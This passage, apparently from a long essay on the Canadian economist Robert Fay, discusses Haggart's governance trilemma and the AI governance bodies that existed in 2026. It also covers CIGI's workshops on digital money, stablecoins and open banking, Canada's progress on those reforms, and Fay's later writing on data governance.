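Blayne Haggart, a political scientist at Brock University in Canada, raised a more basic difficulty in the same month as the Dublin meeting. Haggart (2019), in *Global platform governance and the internet-governance impossibility theorem*, adapted an argument by the economist Dani Rodrik about the world economy. He claimed that democracy, national sovereignty and global platform governance cannot all exist in full at once. A choice of any two limits the third:

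- If countries keep their sovereignty and accept one set of global rules, their voters cannot change those rules.
- If the global rules are to be democratic, there must be some kind of worldwide political community, which does not exist.
- If each country's voters decide for themselves, the rules will differ from place to place.

Haggart preferred the last of these, with minimal international rules to help the national systems work together. He tested his argument on Facebook's Oversight Board, a human rights approach by the UN expert David Kaye, a British government plan and a speech by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. He did not assess the DSB, so applying his argument to it goes beyond his paper.

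A Digital Stability Board that wrote identical rules for everyone would face the trilemma, but Fay always allowed for "domestic variation to reflect national values and customs", which brings him close to Haggart's position. In the marketplace example, countries share a way of explaining decisions but keep their own definitions of fraud. Both men also objected to the European Union setting rules for countries that had no say in them.

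The difficulty also arises with social media content, elections and similar subjects that Fay wanted the board to cover. Countries differ so much on these that a common standard would have to be either very general or unacceptable to some of them. If the board allowed for national differences, it would do less to reduce the fragmentation that Fay complained of.

Haggart would probably also have preferred Fay's first choice of sponsor. He argued that undemocratic governments should not have the same standing as democratic ones in making these rules, and the G20 gives China, Russia and Saudi Arabia full membership.

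### What exists in 2026

The G20 has not created a Digital Stability Board. Fay had hoped India would take up the idea during its G20 presidency, which ended in 2023. The Financial Stability Board now works on AI, but only as it affects finance.

The United Nations has gone further with two new bodies, described in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026). Governments, researchers and civil society groups took part in the first meeting of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a preliminary report on risks and opportunities there. The panel does some of the risk assessment Fay had in mind, and the Dialogue gives countries outside the data realms a place to speak. Neither is a counterpart to the DSB's working group on standards or its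 reviews of platforms.

Others have continued to use the FSB as a model. The UN's advisory body on AI suggested in 2023 that the FSB's monitoring of risks across the financial system could inspire a "techno-prudential" approach to AI. The SCSP proposal is much closer to Fay's and credits him with having "led the way" in adapting the FSB to digital technology. Its Forum on AI Risk and Resilience would begin under the G20, operate without a treaty, and rely on countries reviewing one another's regulators.

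Unlike Fay, who wanted only government officials in the plenary, SCSP would give large AI companies a vote. States together would have twice as many votes as the companies, and states with more qualifying AI companies would get a larger share of the states' votes. Giving companies a vote might persuade them to cooperate, but dividing the states' votes this way would give the most votes to countries that already lead in AI, whereas Fay wanted to give the other countries more say.

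In the United States, a proposal based on a different financial body was getting attention in the summer of 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed an American-led body to check the most advanced AI models before release. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under government oversight. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published that July, suggested that the industry and the US administration could soon agree on something similar. Such a body could have direct access to the companies' models, which the DSB would have struggled to get, but the countries outside Fay's data realms would still have little say in its rules.

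## Digital money, data and competition: projects at CIGI

Fay's longest documented project on Canadian policy at CIGI was about digital money. He ran it with David Dodge, a former Governor of the Bank of Canada, and Bennett Jones, the law firm where Dodge was a senior adviser. Fay also lectured on the data economy, hosted a workshop on competition policy and advised Ontario's privacy commissioner.

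CIGI credited Fay in its reports as managing director, alongside the editors and the graphic designer. This credit shows that he oversaw the programme, but it does not mean he wrote the reports.

### Central bank money, stablecoins and open banking

Most money is already digital, and commercial banks create most of it. A bank deposit is a bank's promise to pay its customer, while a banknote is a claim on the central bank. A central bank digital currency (CBDC) would be an electronic version of the banknote. Households and businesses would use a retail CBDC, and financial institutions would use a wholesale one to pay each other.

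A stablecoin is a private digital token that its issuer promises to keep at a fixed value, often one US dollar. The issuer's ability to keep that promise depends on its reserves. Suppose an issuer sells 100 million tokens for a dollar each and invests the money as its reserves. If the reserves fall to $95 million and everybody wants to cash in, the last holders to do so lose out. Regulators therefore care which assets an issuer holds and how quickly it must pay people back.

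Open banking lets customers tell their bank to share their account data with another company over a secure, standard connection. Someone looking for a loan, for example, could show a rival lender two years of income and spending and perhaps get a better offer.

### The 2021 workshop

Twenty-five people from universities, central banks, payment companies and other organisations met online on 25 August 2021 to discuss what Canada should do about these issues. Fay and Dodge welcomed them, and Fay chaired the session on international developments.

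The resulting report, CIGI and Bennett Jones' *Canada and the Digitalization of Money* (2021), lists CIGI's managing editor, Michael Den Tandt, as rapporteur but names no author. CIGI later cited it as the work of Fay, Dodge and three others, and Bennett Jones also describes Dodge and Fay as co-authors. Fay very probably helped to write it, but it is not a statement of his opinions. It summarises a discussion in which nobody could be quoted by name, and it states that it does not represent any individual's views.

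Participants broadly agreed on four priorities:

- finish modernising the payments system, including the Real-Time Rail, a network for instant retail payments that was to open in 2022
- introduce open banking
- pass a modern law on privacy and data
- adopt standards for digital identification, so that people can prove who they are online

They were less sure about a CBDC. The case looked strong for wholesale payments, but a retail CBDC needed a problem to solve. In some countries it could reach people without bank accounts, but nearly all Canadians have one. A public currency might also compete with private ones. However, if the central bank could not keep up with private firms, its currency would be a poor alternative and regulation might work better.

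The strongest argument for preparing a retail CBDC was that Canada would probably have to issue one to protect its own money if other large central banks did. This argument depends entirely on what other countries do, and in 2021 no large central bank had committed to issuing one.

Royal Bank of Canada, Interac (the bank-owned payment network) and a payments industry association took part, but no consumer organisation did. The report favoured the digital identification standards that the CIO Strategy Council was developing, and one of the council's vice presidents took part. Bennett Jones advises financial clients on policy. This doesn't make the recommendations wrong, but it does make the participants' agreement weaker evidence of what the Canadian public wanted.

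### Three steps for Canada

Dodge and Fay then made their case in an article for the *Globe and Mail*, apparently in the autumn of 2021. According to a summary by Bennett Jones, they urged Canada to take three steps:

- deliver the modern payments system and the secure data transfer that open banking needs
- update the law on privacy and data, and adopt industry standards for digital identification
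- close the gaps in financial regulation that new kinds of business had opened up

The steps closely follow the workshop's priorities. Because Dodge and Fay signed the article, it is better evidence of Fay's own position than either workshop report.

Fay, Dodge and four others also wrote *Deciding on a Digital Dollar* (2022), about what Canada would need to do before it could issue a CBDC.

### The 2023 workshop

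The mood was more impatient at a later workshop on 7 March 2023, where Fay chaired the closing discussion on whether Canada had the right institutions and priorities. CIGI and Bennett Jones' *Digitalization of Payments and Currency* (2023) lists no author, and there is no other evidence that Fay wrote it.

Participants blamed much of the delay on the big banks, which profit from the existing system. They noted that interchange fees, which financial institutions charge for processing payments, were six times as high in Canada as in the European Union. They also questioned the decision to build the Real-Time Rail on Interac's messaging system, which was three decades old and belonged to the major banks.

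Brazil offered an alternative in Pix, an instant payment system run by its central bank. The bank requires the major financial institutions to join and allows other companies to do so. Payments are cheap or free, and private firms can build their own services on top of the system. Participants suggested that a public alternative might disrupt the Canadian market as well. But the Central Bank of Brazil has a mandate to promote competition, which most central banks lack, so Canada could not simply copy Pix.

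For open banking, participants looked to Australia, which gave consumers a general right to share their data, starting with banking and extending to energy and telecoms. The scheme made data sharing available for about 99 per cent of consumer bank accounts, though that figure doesn't measure how many customers used it.

Participants were less enthusiastic about stablecoins because several prominent cryptocurrency firms had collapsed in the previous year. They thought the coins' usefulness outside cryptocurrency trading was "far from proven". They suggested regulating issuers in the same way as deposit-taking institutions where the risks were the same, and encouraging people to use the coins for payments rather than savings.

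### What has happened to the three steps

Canada has made uneven progress. The Real-Time Rail missed its 2022 launch date. As of January 2026, it was due to open later that year, according to *The Window Is Closing* (Zelmer and MacKenzie 2026), a paper for the C.D. Howe Institute, a Canadian think tank. Parliament passed a first law on open banking in June 2024 but left much of the framework for later legislation.

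Privacy reform has gone worse. Bill C-11, the government's first attempt, had already died when Dodge and Fay wrote. Its successor, Bill C-27, died in January 2025 when the government ended the parliamentary session. Part of the difficulty, identified in the workshops, is that Ottawa shares power over privacy with the provinces. It cannot, for instance, legislate alone to give everyone the right to move their data between companies. In 2023, participants still saw the lack of a Canadian digital identification system as an obstacle to open banking.

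The government has done more to close the regulatory gaps. A 2021 law put payment companies under Bank of Canada supervision, and the Stablecoin Act, introduced with the 2025 federal budget, designates the Bank as regulator of stablecoin issuers. Issuers must hold reserves and redeem their coins at full value. As of January 2026, the detailed rules, including which assets would count as reserves, were still to come.

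The Act also bans issuers from paying interest, which should discourage people from using stablecoins as savings accounts, much as participants had suggested in 2023. Zelmer and MacKenzie want the government to reconsider the ban because US exchanges can pay interest on US dollar coins, so Canadians might prefer those to Canadian dollar coins. Mark Zelmer had led the response to the stablecoin presentation at the 2023 workshop, so people involved in the project did not all agree on the ban.

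The Bank of Canada paused work on a retail CBDC in 2024, citing privacy and security concerns from a public consultation. The 2023 workshop report had hardly mentioned privacy in its discussion of CBDCs, and had advised governments to lead rather than wait for consensus. That now looks like a serious misjudgement of the politics. The workshops' case for a wholesale CBDC was stronger and has held up better. Zelmer and MacKenzie want at least a wholesale CBDC, so that people can reliably exchange different stablecoins for one another and for ordinary dollars.

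Fay and Dodge's influence is hard to judge. Officials from the Bank of Canada and the finance department attended both workshops and would have heard the advice. But the government was already working on payments, open banking and privacy, and the big American push for stablecoins came in 2025.

### How data changed the economy

In May 2020 Fay and Dan Ciuriak, a CIGI senior fellow and former deputy chief economist at Canada's foreign ministry, gave a lecture for the Canada School of Public Service. Ciuriak explained the economics and Fay the policy. Ciuriak (2018), a CIGI paper, had already covered the data-driven economy.

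Their subject was intangible assets such as patents, software, brands and data, which have no physical form. A slide showed these rising from 17 per cent of the market value of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, in 1975 to 91 per cent in 2019. Analysts usually make such estimates by subtracting a company's physical and financial assets from its stock market value and counting the rest as intangible. A stock market boom therefore raises the figure even if companies have created nothing new.

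Ciuriak gave several reasons why data tend to produce very large companies. More data improve predictions, and different kinds of data are worth more when combined. Users also attract other users. Once a company has built a good AI system, it can copy it around the world at almost no cost.

Data also give companies an advantage over their customers. Suppose one person would pay $80 for a product and another would pay $50. A seller who doesn't know this might charge both $50 and take in $100. A seller with enough data can charge each person their limit and take in $130, and the first customer pays $30 more.

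Ciuriak thought Canada was good at starting technology companies but bad at keeping their valuable intellectual property. He compared it to a Monopoly player who goes round the board collecting $200 and paying rent to everyone else. But he thought the leading companies could eventually lose their position. Facebook had displaced MySpace, and TikTok had come from almost nowhere.

Fay said his half of the lecture drew on the work of CIGI's fellows. He wanted better rules for data, more attention to standards and, in some areas, an active industrial policy. He remembered the term "industrial policy" being almost unmentionable in government 15 years earlier.

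His best example was a contact-tracing app for a pandemic. Even if the app works perfectly and enough people use it, somebody has to decide who may store the data, when to destroy them and what happens if a user withdraws consent. Recording age and race could help researchers, but it could also lead to profiling. If the data cross a border, it may be unclear whose law applies.

The two men disagreed about how AI would affect workers. Ciuriak expected people to keep finding jobs but to receive a smaller share of national income, as more of it went to the owners of AI. Fay was "a little bit more optimistic" because he thought AI lacked human ingenuity and creativity, a view that was common in 2020 but is much harder to defend now. He did agree that income distribution was the bigger problem and that Canada's safety net had gaps.

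### Competition policy

If data favour large companies, competition law may have to change. Fay and Kean Birch, a York University professor, hosted a CIGI workshop on this issue in January 2023, while the government was consulting on Competition Act reform. Birch and 'Damola Adediji wrote the background paper, and Keldon Bester, a CIGI fellow, was rapporteur. Fay's documented roles were host and speaker.

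Participants wanted companies to make it easier for users to move their data and for rival services to connect. They also wanted the Competition Bureau to study digital markets and to consider the value of data when reviewing mergers. That December, Parliament gave the Bureau the power to compel information for market studies, though others had also been asking for this.

A more unusual idea was a public data utility, which would connect government data and make them available to Canadian companies. CIGI cited a 2021 opinion piece by Fay and Michel Girard that proposed putting Statistics Canada at the centre of a national data-sharing system. A utility might help new companies catch up, but the government does not hold the records of searches, purchases and clicks that give the big platforms their advantage.

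Making companies share data can also conflict with privacy. When New York City moved to make food delivery apps share customer data with restaurants, the companies objected on privacy grounds. Participants suspected the companies were acting out of self-interest, but customers might have the same objection.

Some participants doubted that digital markets needed new remedies, pointing out that telephone regulators had long dealt with companies that controlled a network their rivals needed. Others worried that reform was too late, and that rules on AI would matter more than competition law in the next phase.

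### Advising and teaching

Fay served on an 18-member committee that advised Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner. Its other members included privacy lawyers, health executives and a police technology chief, and its advice was not binding. The commissioner later replaced the committee with a permanent council. Her office lists Fay as a council member for 2021–25 but does not attribute any particular advice to him.

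According to the biography that the IPC published in 2020, Fay set up and led the Bank of Canada's first research division for structural analysis, which covered labour markets, productivity and exchange rates.

The lecture with Ciuriak opened a series of ten events that CIGI and the Canada School of Public Service ran from May 2020 to June 2021. More than 1,100 people registered for it. Later events dealt with intellectual property, cyber security, digital identity and standards. Fay's role is clear only for the opening lecture, where he said CIGI planned to cover the same topics in more depth later.

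### Writing since February 2024

In November 2024, nine months after he stopped being managing director, Fay returned to data in a Tech Policy Press article, *To Unleash the True Value of Data, We Need Better Governance* (Fay, 2024). He argued that the value of data depends on what people can do with them, which depends on the rules for collecting, using and sharing them. Good rules can therefore make data more valuable.

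Most data regulation protects individuals and their personal data. Fay wanted it to cover everyone involved in producing and using data, and he wanted wider use of data trusts and cooperatives, in which people control their data jointly. He also wanted clearer markets for data, with rules for recording where data come from and making them usable across systems. China had already opened local exchanges for trading AI datasets. Fay suggested that governments might provide some basic digital infrastructure, since a few large firms controlled so much of it.

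Finally, Fay proposed cooperation across borders and between governments, companies and civil society. His example was the Global Platform Governance Network, which CIGI had set up in 2020 with Reset, an organisation that also funds Tech Policy Press. Fay said the network had shown that people could work together without agreeing on everything. Such cooperation may be enough for exchanging ideas, but binding rules on data need governments to agree on at least the main points. In an essay published the same month for a CIGI series on the value of data, Aaronson (2024) found that international negotiations had made little progress.

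Fay was more cautious about new institutions than in 2019. He wrote that they "may be required" but that creating them would be very difficult in the current climate. He did not mention the Digital Stability Board.
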